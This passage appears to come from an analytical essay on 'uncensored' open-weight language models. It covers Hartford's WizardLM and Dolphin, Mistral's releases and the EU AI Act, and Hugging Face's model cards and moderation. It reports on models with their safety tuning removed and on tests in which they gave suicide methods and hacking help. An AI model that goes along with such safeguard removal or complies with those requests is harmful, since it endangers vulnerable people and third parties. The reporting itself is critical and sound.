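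Hartford published some of these objections himself. In a follow-up post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he had GPT-4 argue against his essay, explaining that his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery". GPT-4 wrote that a toaster doesn't have far-reaching effects on society, and that a hate group might want its own model too. He then had GPT-4 defend the essay, and it wrote that society lets people drive and punishes those who break the rules. Hartford found merit on both sides but judged his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

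Punishing misuse after the fact, as the law does with driving, works for some harms. Fraud has victims who complain, and police have long investigated it without help from the makers of the tools used. But punishment requires finding the culprit, and someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer. Punishment also comes too late to prevent an attack that kills many people.

Ownership was also less clear than Hartford's slogan suggests. The computer may have been his, but WizardLM was built on LLaMA, which Meta had licensed only for noncommercial research. Many people who use uncensored models don't run them on their own computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) identified 52 websites that offered such models as a service. One was Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, which ran two models from Hartford's later Dolphin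 family under names that hid their origin. Its subscribers own neither the model nor the computer it runs on, and Muah.AI decides what the model will do for them. Of the 52 websites, 25 used models whose licences ruled out commercial use, so licences seem to have restrained these businesses little more than safety tuning did.

### Composable alignment

Hartford's remaining and most constructive argument is for what he calls *composable alignment*. Developers would publish a model that follows instructions but has no rules of its own, and users would add the rules they want. "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of," he writes. That is an exaggeration, since his own models show that people can change rules somebody else has put in. Still, adding rules to a model with none is presumably easier than working against existing ones.

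He later told the technology news site 404 Media that alignment belongs "in the hands of the service providers", so that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A could each have their own AI. This would probably work well for Disney, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and would add rules without being asked.

The ownership argument concerns a person running a model at home, with no service provider involved, who wants the model precisely because it has no rules. That person and Disney would use the same published file, but only Disney is likely to add rules to it. Composability therefore answers the worry about harm only if somebody adds them.

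It is hard to establish how often developers write their own rules. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and found that 30% relied on Dolphin. The study attributes this mainly to convenience, because Ollama offers Dolphin by default and a developer can add it with one command. It didn't count how many of these developers wrote their own rules, but people tend to keep defaults, and the default here is a model with its safety tuning removed.

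### The model card and the missing toaster

Hartford's model cards take the same position. QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, published under Hartford's company name, says the model is intended to have no alignment built in, so that "alignment (of any sort) can be added separately". Here the essay's language explains a specific decision in the document that comes with the model, a test that Stability AI's language mostly failed.

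The card states the main risk plainly: "An uncensored model has no guardrails." It gives scores on standard tests, such as 56.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam and about 13% on school mathematics problems. It reports no safety tests, so it gives no measure of how often the model will help with a crime.

Such a test would have been useful even to people who dislike refusals. In *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a discussion thread about an uncensored model on Hugging Face, most users mock the complaint in the title. One jokes that the model scratched their car and stole apples from their yard. Another writes, more seriously, that people should be free to choose their own values. But one user asks what "uncensored" means, because the model still declines some requests as illegal and dangerous and seemed to need "some reassurance".

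The rest of the WizardLM card says that users are responsible for whatever they do with the model, as they would be with "any dangerous object such as a knife, gun, lighter, or car", and that publishing its output is the same as publishing their own words. The essay closes with a similar warning about a knife, a car and a lighter, and the card adds the gun. The ownership argument used such objects, along with a toaster, as examples of things that obey their owners, but the warnings leave out the toaster and use the objects as examples of things that can kill people. Guns illustrate personal responsibility vividly, but many countries also restrict who may sell or buy them, and a free download has no point of sale where buyers could be checked.

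The card is right that somebody who publishes a libel can't blame the software, but its comparison leaves out the maker. Hartford deliberately changed how WizardLM behaved and then gave the result to everyone, which is different from selling kitchen knives. Stability AI had also made users responsible, but its licence forbade certain harmful uses, while this warning doesn't forbid any.

### Andreessen Horowitz's grants

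On 30 August 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced grants for open-source AI developers. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the projects that advance the field, alongside security research and making models run on weak computers. The firm took no shares in exchange and wanted recipients to work "without the pressure to generate financial returns".

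Hartford, one of the recipients, said the firm paid for Dolphin's computing and had no control over the project, except to decide whether he should thank it in the model card. Another grant went to TheBloke, a developer who converts models into formats for home computers. TheBloke credits the firm on the model card for *Llama2 70B Chat Uncensored*.

404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI* appeared about a week after the announcement. Its reporter asked Dolphin about suicide. Dolphin gave a warning and a hotline number but described methods when the reporter insisted. ChatGPT declined to answer. When asked how to round up Jews in the United States, Dolphin explained why this was wrong but, when pressed, suggested which government agencies would have to cooperate. An older uncensored WizardLM answered the same question with a plan for detaining undocumented immigrants.

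The suicide test is the hardest one for the ownership argument. The argument covers the case because the harm falls on the owner. But it protects the freedom to make one's own choices, and somebody in a crisis may be less able to make them than at any other time.

404 Media was not hostile to open models in general. It praised open software such as Signal and Linux, and it quoted Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in training data at the Mozilla Foundation. Birhane preferred flawed public data to OpenAI's secrecy because "at least we know more". This is a serious argument for publishing data and weights, but it doesn't support removing refusals, because researchers can study a published model equally well with its refusals intact.

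Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the grants as part of a "culture war" between people who want to make AI safe through central control and people who want to spread it widely. He expected them to help Andreessen Horowitz present itself as siding with the "little guy". Clark was not a neutral observer, since his company sells access to closed models. But the firm did have something to gain. Hartford mentioned a planned dinner for recipients, "in hopes that some startup ideas may spark", and a venture capital firm makes its money from start-ups, which benefit from free models. Belief and self-interest could each explain the grants, which paid for at least one influential model.

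### How many there are, and what they are for

Three studies have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, each in its own way.

| Study | How it found the models | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, August 2025 | Started from 1,218 known examples and traced links to other models and training data | 11,598 models, about three-quarters of them compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj, October 2025 | Searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads |
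| 10a Labs, September 2026 | Searched for keywords and prolific accounts, then sorted the results with GPT-5 | 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies, published from January 2024 to March 2026 |

Lin and colleagues report more than 19 million downloads for one model, Mistral 7B, but it is a base model that its developer released without moderation, and nobody had removed any safety tuning from it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) avoids counting most such models by looking for signs of deliberate modification. The models in that study had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model from Alibaba, and their pages made up less than half a percent of everything on Hugging Face. Downloads can also outnumber users, since a user who starts a fresh cloud computer may download the same model again.

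The number of uncensored models is growing quickly. 10a Labs found that developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until easier software arrived in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, puts the number of models of one common type at more than 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

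Most of these models probably do what their makers promise. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

Lin and colleagues also searched the models' descriptions for stated purposes, and a model could have several. The most common was general uncensored content, with 5,056 models. Sexual role-play had 3,446, sexual content 2,411 and sexual storytelling 2,369. Unrestricted coding had 807, offensive cybersecurity 413 and hateful speech 238. These counts fit Hartford's argument about fiction and erotica much better than his argument about Democrats and Muslims. His own list of reasons ended with "sexy stories and the lulz", and one commenter under his essay guessed that sexual use was the real motive, writing "we know you just wanna erp", short for erotic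 role-play.

Descriptions can't show how much crime there is, because a fraudster has no reason to state a purpose. Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as crime. Lin and colleagues class sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, which is too broad because it includes legal fiction between adults, although some of the material they found involved child sexual abuse. Among 229 applications on GitHub, their two reviewers judged 14 malicious, all for role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler, and judged most of the others benign. 10a Labs classed 25% of its 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but it relied on an AI classifier and didn't check the results against human judgements, so the true share could be well below a quarter.

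The search results also look more like a few popular products than the model for every group that the movement wanted. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies in 10a Labs' data, and nearly a third of the applications relied on one man's family of models. However, the searches could have missed a Catholic or Republican model built on Dolphin, since it might not mention censorship.

By 2026 some makers had moved from ownership to a larger claim about power. The developer of one program for removing refusals told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". People who make this argument, unlike the toaster argument, can accept that others may get hurt, because they hold that a permanent imbalance of power would be worse. But the argument fits poorly with the models people actually modify. In 10a Labs' data the most common size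 was three to eight billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. A model that can run on a laptop won't do much to balance the power of a company with a data centre, even if it can write the scene a novelist wants.

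## Mistral 7B and the case against an AI oligopoly

Hartford made his uncensored models by removing other developers' refusals. In late September 2023 Mistral AI, a five-month-old start-up in Paris, published a model that had few refusals to begin with. Its founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had come from Google DeepMind and Meta. In a short statement on why AI models should be open, they presented the release as a challenge to the companies they had left.

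### A link, a licence and a late notice

Mistral released Mistral 7B by tweeting a magnet link, a string of text that tells a BitTorrent program which file to fetch. Strangers had spread LLaMA the same way about seven months earlier, against Meta's wishes. By choosing to distribute its own model this way, Mistral gave up any chance of a staged release.

Mistral 7B was released as a 13.4-gigabyte download (The Next Web, *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model*, 2023) under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It had 7.3 billion parameters but beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nearly every test Mistral ran. Smith (2023), in *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*, put the computing cost of making the model at $400,000 to $450,000, against more than $100 million for GPT-4.

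Mistral released a base version and a chat version called Instruct, which it fine-tuned on public datasets. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), now includes a warning that Instruct "does not have any moderation mechanism". 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports, citing an archived copy of the announcement, that Mistral added the warning only after Paul Röttger, the researcher behind the XSTest study of Llama 2's refusals, posted examples of what the model would write.

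Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* says in a similar notice that the base version is a pretrained model "and therefore" has no moderation. That is reasonable, since Llama 2's base version had no safety tuning either. But it doesn't explain why Instruct had no moderation, since Mistral had trained it to hold conversations and could also have trained it to refuse harmful requests.

### The founding statement

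Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) argued that openness fights censorship and bias, that the company could build "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly", and that open models would soon overtake proprietary ones. These claims rest on quite different assumptions.

Mistral's complaint about censorship was that the provider of a closed model fully controls what the model writes. With the weights, "application developers can customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". This shifts power from the company that trained the model to the companies that build on it. A person using a bank's chatbot has no more say than before, because the bank now chooses the tone. Hartford wanted users to have that choice.

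Mistral also expected public institutions and companies to audit open models for flaws. Access to the weights helps because an auditor can run any test in private on a version that won't change. But Mistral didn't publish the training data, where an auditor would look for the source of a bias.

Mistral 7B's licence did more to weaken the AI oligopoly than Mistral's own arrival, which only added one more seller to a market with few. Under Apache 2.0, any company could host the model and charge for access without paying Mistral, so customers who disliked one supplier could buy the same model from another.

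The prediction that open models "will quickly outperform proprietary solutions for most use cases" relied on the history of Linux and web browsers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because thousands of programmers improve a shared version of Linux, while people who fine-tune Mistral 7B mostly produce separate variants. The next base model still has to come from somebody with a data centre. Three years later, Mistral's best open model scored 26 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026). The best open models from China scored 32, and the leading closed model scored 59. These scores don't fully refute the prediction, which covered only "most use cases", because plenty of office work doesn't need the best model.

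Mistral doesn't seem to have relied on the prediction itself. In the same statement, it announced proprietary models for paying customers, and Mensch told Smith on release day that better performance was one reason people would buy them. These customers would at least receive the weights and code.

The statement never uses the word "democratize". The word appears later, in Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, which describes the founders as "determined to democratize AI". The 2023 text is more useful than most democratization language because it connects openness to a specific choice about safeguards, namely that application developers should set them.

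### Safeguards in the application

The argument for this division of labour, much like Hartford's for composable alignment, is that services need different limits, so the people who run them should set those limits. Röttger tried 178 prompts on the model before anyone had set any. In his list and 404 Media's own tests, the model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife. Its refusals followed no obvious pattern. It gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street but suggested a therapist when asked how to beat one's wife. The public datasets probably contained some refusals from other chatbots, as WizardLM's had.

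Röttger's main complaint was about disclosure. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that a company offering an unmoderated model should have been "explicit about that from the get go". This is hard for Mistral to answer on its own principles, because if application developers are responsible for the safeguards, they need to know that the model comes without any.

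Mistral didn't immediately reply to 404 Media, but it added the notices. In October, *Mistral 7B*, the technical paper on the model, described two safeguards that developers could add. The description doesn't mention the critics, but it is the nearest thing to a reply.

One safeguard was a short instruction, placed before the user's message, to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". With it, Instruct declined all 175 unsafe prompts in Mistral's test. The instruction lowered Instruct's score on a ten-point conversation test from 6.84 to 6.58, while Llama 2's longer instruction lowered it to 6.38. With Mistral's instruction, Instruct still explained how to kill a Linux process, which Llama 2 refused to do with its own instruction.

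The other safeguard used the model as a moderator, sorting prompts and answers into acceptable ones and several kinds of harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6% for acceptable prompts. At those rates, if a developer received 1,000 acceptable prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, the moderator would wrongly block 44 of the acceptable prompts and let through about six of the harmful ones.

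These are good results for a four-sentence instruction, and they support Mistral's view that an honest developer can add safeguards easily. But Jiang and colleagues give no figure for how often Instruct complied without the instruction, which is how Röttger's critics would expect a malicious user to run it. That user would only have to delete the instruction, whereas removing Llama 2's safety tuning took some retraining.

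Mistral may have left out safety tuning on principle or because it was in a hurry, but it seems to have done so in two models in a row, which looks more like a choice. It called Instruct a "quick demonstration" and wrote that it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. When its next open model, Mixtral, came out in December 2023, VentureBeat's *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance* quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick's observation that it also seemed to have "no safety guardrails".

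The venture firm a16z, which also funded Hartford's Dolphin, listed "less restrictive filtering" among the merits of Mistral's models when it announced its investment that winter. The round raised €385 million.

Mistral did add safeguards to its own products. It sells a moderation service that developers can customize, and *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) notes that the same system moderates Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat.

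### Mistral Large and the licences that followed

On 26 February 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large, its best model at the time, and kept the weights private. Customers could use it through Mistral's own service or Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also agreed to invest €15 million in Mistral. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that the partnership annoyed members of the European Parliament and led to an EU antitrust review, because regulators feared that a large American company had gained too much influence over Europe's leading AI company.

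Readers who finished Mistral's founding statement could have expected a closed model. Still, Mistral had raised money and political support as the alternative to the AI oligopoly, and five months after its first release it was selling access to its best model through one of the oligopoly's largest members.

Mistral's licences have varied since then. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and noncommercial use only, terms similar to those Meta first set for LLaMA. It returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Small 3 in January 2025. In an interview that March for *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025), Mensch described a renewed focus on open models as a way to compete with China's DeepSeek. Mistral also released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI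 Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" because it called the model open source while withholding the training data.

Competition explains these changes better than the statement does, though Mistral never withdrew it. When Mistral had few strong open competitors, it could restrict its best models and charge for them. Once DeepSeek was giving away better models, Mistral had little to gain from a noncommercial licence.

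### The AI Act's exemptions

While Mistral was publishing its first models, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The company's adviser Cédric O, a former minister under President Macron, lobbied against tougher provisions, although he had earlier supported stricter regulation of technology. Nolan reports that the French transparency authority later found nothing wrong with his move to the private sector. In November 2023, Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products and not the models underneath them, the same division of labour as in the founding statement. That month France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

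They got only part of what they wanted, since the final Act has binding rules but treats open-source models more lightly. Mistral was not solely responsible for that lighter treatment, because Hugging Face, GitHub and others had asked for better treatment of open source in July 2023, before Mistral had released anything.

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2025.

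| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, security and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

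A separate exemption covers finished open-source AI systems, unless they fall under the Act's rules for prohibited uses, high-risk uses or transparency.

"Systemic risk" means that a model is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Mistral 7B was far below it, but Mistral's newest flagship, Large 4, is probably above it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate, they would have reached the threshold in about a month.

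Large 4's licence may disqualify it anyway. Cornelißen explains that Mistral adapted the MIT licence so that anyone who sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement to use Large 4 commercially. The Commission wrote in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence isn't free and open-source if it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

### What came with Large 4

Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In between, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, security companies, "vetted partners, and state authorities" tested a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. This was a short staged release by a company that had begun with a torrent. But Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter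 Large 4 model*, reports that its score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers also received the newer versions, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one people can download.

Mistral's position on safeguards has changed too. In 2023, it let whoever built an application decide which requests the model should refuse. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* advertises "built-in guardrails" and an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious hacking requests from three public tests, the highest Mistral measured for any open model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 94%. Mistral still objects to refusals by other companies, and points out that leading closed models score near zero on one test of defensive work because they refuse to attempt it. Mistral can consistently want a model to repair a flaw but not to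 exploit it in somebody else's system.

At a refusal rate of 96.6%, about one malicious request in 29 still succeeds, and that rate applies to the model before anybody retrains it. Mistral warned that Large 4 might make attacks on other people's systems easier. It promised stronger protections over the coming months, but Cornelißen notes that copies people have already downloaded won't get them.

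When Large 4 was released, its published safety record consisted of a refusal test for hacking, a description of outside testing and a warning, with a full technical report to follow. This is much more than Mistral 7B had, but a hospital can't learn what the outside testers found from a refusal percentage. If Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model, Mistral must test it more widely, but the EU AI Act doesn't require the company to publish the results.

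### Mensch's dark world

By 2026 Mensch was arguing more strongly against an AI oligopoly. According to WIRED, he told a conference in Paris that if most people don't build on open models, they give "way too much power" to companies that will become "state-like" and prevent anyone from competing. "The alternative to open source winning is actually a pretty dark world," he said.

He had a good recent example in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model for two weeks while European companies and governments were trying to get it for its security abilities. No government could have done that to a model already running on a European company's own computers. This is Mistral's strongest argument for open weights, and it requires only that open models be good enough to keep a business running, not that they be the best.

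Concern about Washington is a clearer argument for open models than for Mistral, since a worried company could download DeepSeek instead. WIRED attributes much of the recent growth in open models to Chinese developers. It also calls Mensch's argument "self-serving, but effective", and Stan (2026) remarks in *Mistral CEO* that his pitch for openness "ends at Mistral's door". Mensch has in turn accused American laboratories of seeking regulation to "solidify monopolies" (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026) and of using the safety debate as "a cover for the negligence" of some of them (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). In the same interview he said that companies need systems to contain their AI agents and that Mistral supplies its clients with monitoring, so safeguards in the application had become something Mistral could sell.

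According to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Mensch wrote in an essay that October that the owner of a closed model controls its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Two weeks later Mistral published Large 4. A company that can run it on its own hardware avoids all three kinds of control. But the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 processors, so most customers will have to rent it from a hosting company, which needs Mistral's permission under the new licence.

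## Hugging Face, model cards and community custom

Meta, Eric Hartford and Mistral disagree about how a language model should behave, but people download models from all three at the same website. Its owner, Hugging Face, started in 2016 with a chatbot app for teenagers. It began hosting models in 2019, when it offered programmers versions of GPT-2 and of Google's language model BERT. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 1.1 million new models on the site in 2025, about 3,100 a day.

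Hugging Face describes its mission as to "democratize good machine learning". Democratizing suggests letting anybody publish a model as easily as possible, while "good" suggests asking something of them first. Hugging Face faces that choice thousands of times a day about other people's models, whereas Meta faces it a few times a year about its own. Hugging Face has mostly settled it through the design of its web pages, which determines which boxes an uploader sees, which ones can stay empty and which settings are on by default.

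| | What Hugging Face requires | What it leaves to the uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Nothing | Whether to write one, and what to put in it |
| Licence | Nothing | Whether to name one, and which |
| Gate, where users identify themselves and accept terms before downloading | Nothing | Whether to have one, and whom to let in |
| Label for sensitive content | Staff sometimes ask for it | Otherwise, whether to add it |
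| Content | Nothing illegal, no sexual material involving minors or made without consent | Which safeguards to build |

### Model cards

The model card began as a research proposal, and Hugging Face made it the first thing people see when they open a model's page. Each card is an ordinary text file. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) introduced a new template and a tool for filling it in without programming. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team that first proposed model cards, was working for Hugging Face by then.

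Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists what a card "should" describe, including intended uses, limitations, biases, training data and test results, but nothing enforces these instructions. The site's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or an ethicist, who assesses bias and risks. A hobbyist who retrains a model alone has to fill all three roles.

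The template marks some sections as optional, including the societal impact assessment, which covers whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it for making sexual images of people without their consent. The environmental impact section is not marked optional, but Erfan and colleagues found energy use reported for only 19 of 97,940 models.

The card also has a machine-readable header where the uploader can name the licence, the training datasets and the base model. Many programs fill in some of these fields automatically. The site uses the fields in its search filters, so uploaders who want to attract users have a reason to complete them. They get no comparable reward for disclosing a model's faults, such as giving bad medical advice.

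The results are roughly what you would expect from those incentives. Erfan and colleagues ran a program to extract the documentation from the page of every model with more than 100 downloads. It found a licence for 73% of the models and training datasets for 39%, but technical limitations for only 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. These figures probably understate what people write, because the program didn't find a statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is implausible given that the template has a section for it.

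Many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models have one and that the median card is 238 words long. The longest is 2.8 million words.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and related subjects. They found such sections in 14% of the cards, but about 85% of those had no real content, and nearly all of the empty ones still contained the template's unanswered request for information. The writers of the remaining cards, about 9,700 or 2% of the total, did write something about risk, though many had copied it from another card.

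In an earlier snapshot, from October 2022, 17% of cards had a risk section. Rao and colleagues worry that reporting has got worse since. The fall from 17% to 14% understates the change, because few of the 2022 sections were empty. By their counts, at least 13% of all cards had substantial content about risk in 2022, against 2% two years later. The new template came out between the two snapshots, and it seems to have led many more people to include the headings than to fill them in. But the number of cards with such content roughly doubled over the same period, while the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. So the careful writers probably continued, but a much larger group joined them and left the sections empty.

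The people who did describe risks wrote mostly about bias and offensive output (44% of the risks they mentioned) and about errors and limited ability (37%). Only 4% of the risks concerned malicious use, which accounts for more than 22% of the cases in a public database of harm done by AI. This gap matters on a site that distributes weights, because developers can't cut off malicious users who have downloaded them. Hartford's card for WizardLM is one of the better ones in this respect because it states that the model has no guardrails.

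Estimates depend heavily on which models a researcher picks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers only 100 cards, chosen for variety. About 65% of them mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular four-fifths and found that the popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers. Good documentation may attract users, or the companies that make popular models may simply be able to pay someone to write it. People now expect a decent card from a well-known developer, but for other developers the card is closer to a standard form supplied with the software.

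### Gates and warning labels

A model on Hugging Face is ungated unless its author turns gating on. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then share their username and email address with the author, who can also ask for more information. Hugging Face mentions early access to research models before a wider release as a common use. Any hobbyist can therefore set up the kind of staged release that OpenAI had to arrange in 2019 through private agreements with four institutions.

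Gated models made up 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from almost none in 2022, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. On its Hugging Face page, Meta tells users to accept the licence, fill in their information and wait up to a few days for a review. But an approved user can upload a converted copy if the licence allows it, and that copy is ungated by default. The gate therefore doesn't limit access to a popular model for long, though it does show the first users the licence and record who they are, which Meta's lawyers probably value.

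The label for sensitive content restricts even less. An author can add the tag "not-for-all-audiences", which makes visitors click through a warning to see the page, but users can turn the warning off permanently in their settings. Hugging Face staff sometimes propose the tag. A moderator who posts as no-mad did so for one model in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. The label helps people avoid opening a page of pornography at work, but it doesn't protect a person whose face the model can reproduce.

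### Complaints

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) named consent as a core value and promised that staff would intervene in conflicts between users "only when necessary". The policy forbids illegal content and sexual content made without explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which summarizes the current version, users must also take steps to reduce the risk before they upload anything that others could use to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts.

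Enforcement relies a good deal on users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model gives a reason, and the site then opens a public discussion. This is fairly democratic, since everyone can read the complaint and the reply. But it may deter a woman from reporting a model that makes naked pictures of her, because she would have to say so in public.

Hugging Face staff also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the moderator no-mad flagged a Space (a page where visitors can try a model in their browser) after one such report. The moderator asked the owner to add guardrails or remove the offending images, and offered to reinstate the page afterwards. In another case, no-mad told an owner that "as the provider of the service, you are responsible" for keeping it within the law and the site's guidelines. Mistral similarly left safeguards to whoever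 built the application, but Hugging Face sometimes checks whether those safeguards exist.

An early case shows how much weight Hugging Face gave to documentation. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from 4chan's notoriously racist politics board. Hugging Face at first kept the model online, partly because its card warned people about the problem, but switched off the feature that let visitors try it on the page. Soon afterwards it disabled downloads too, despite the warning.

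404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* identified a gap in the platform's written rules. Users had moved these image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them under pressure from payment companies. Hugging Face's policy prohibited sexual images made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. A model that can draw a particular actress isn't itself a sexual image, and it produces one only when a user asks for it.

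The evidence is better for Spaces, where Hugging Face often supplies the computers as well as the storage. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) had a language model read the source code of the site's most-liked Spaces for making images and video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked what users asked for. The models behind these Spaces might still refuse explicit requests, so the researchers asked nine leading image-editing models to make a topless version of an AI-generated photograph of a person, and seven complied.

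For a week the researchers also ran image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests. An AI classifier labeled 73% of them sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualize the person in the picture. Among the sexual requests, 6.7% involved a minor. The share of *people* making such requests could be well below 73%, because users who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again. The researchers deliberately stored nothing that would identify repeat users. Even a much lower share would be alarming, because nobody had advertised the pages as sexual.

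eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the security firm Protect AI scans models for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. The site thus routinely screens for harm to people who download models, while protection for everyone else depends much more on uploaders and reports. The difference is partly technical, because a scanner can recognize malicious code more easily than a model's potential for abuse. But the company may also have more reason to protect downloaders, who are its users, than the people in the photographs, who usually aren't.

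In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban, starting on 2 December, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban would make some of these voluntary safeguards compulsory for image tools in Europe.

### Whose models people download

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work for the company, which has an interest in showing that its site spreads power. But some of the results are unflattering, and outsiders couldn't have done the study as well because the public download counts are less precise.

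The study covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To keep automated software from distorting the totals, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons they also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because some programs repeatedly fetch obsolete models that nobody uses. Paid annotators then recorded details of 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads.

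| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Models from unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Models from community groups | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Models with available training data | 79.3% | 39.8% |
| Models with undisclosed training data | 9.8% | 43.1% |

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of Hugging Face downloads. Then Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people began publishing small add-on files that let it reproduce an artist's style or a character's face. The three companies' share fell steeply. Among models less than a year old, China overtook the United States in the year to August 2025, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had about 14%, and downloads were becoming more concentrated again.

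Some of the apparent spread of power comes from repackaging. The most downloaded publisher in that last year, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, a group that compresses other developers' models so that they run on home computers. In a simple count, downloads of its version of a Qwen model are attributed to the group rather than to Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculated shares by the original model's developer. By that measure, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20% to more than half. So the spread is real, though smaller developers have been better at adapting models than at replacing the companies that train the largest ones.

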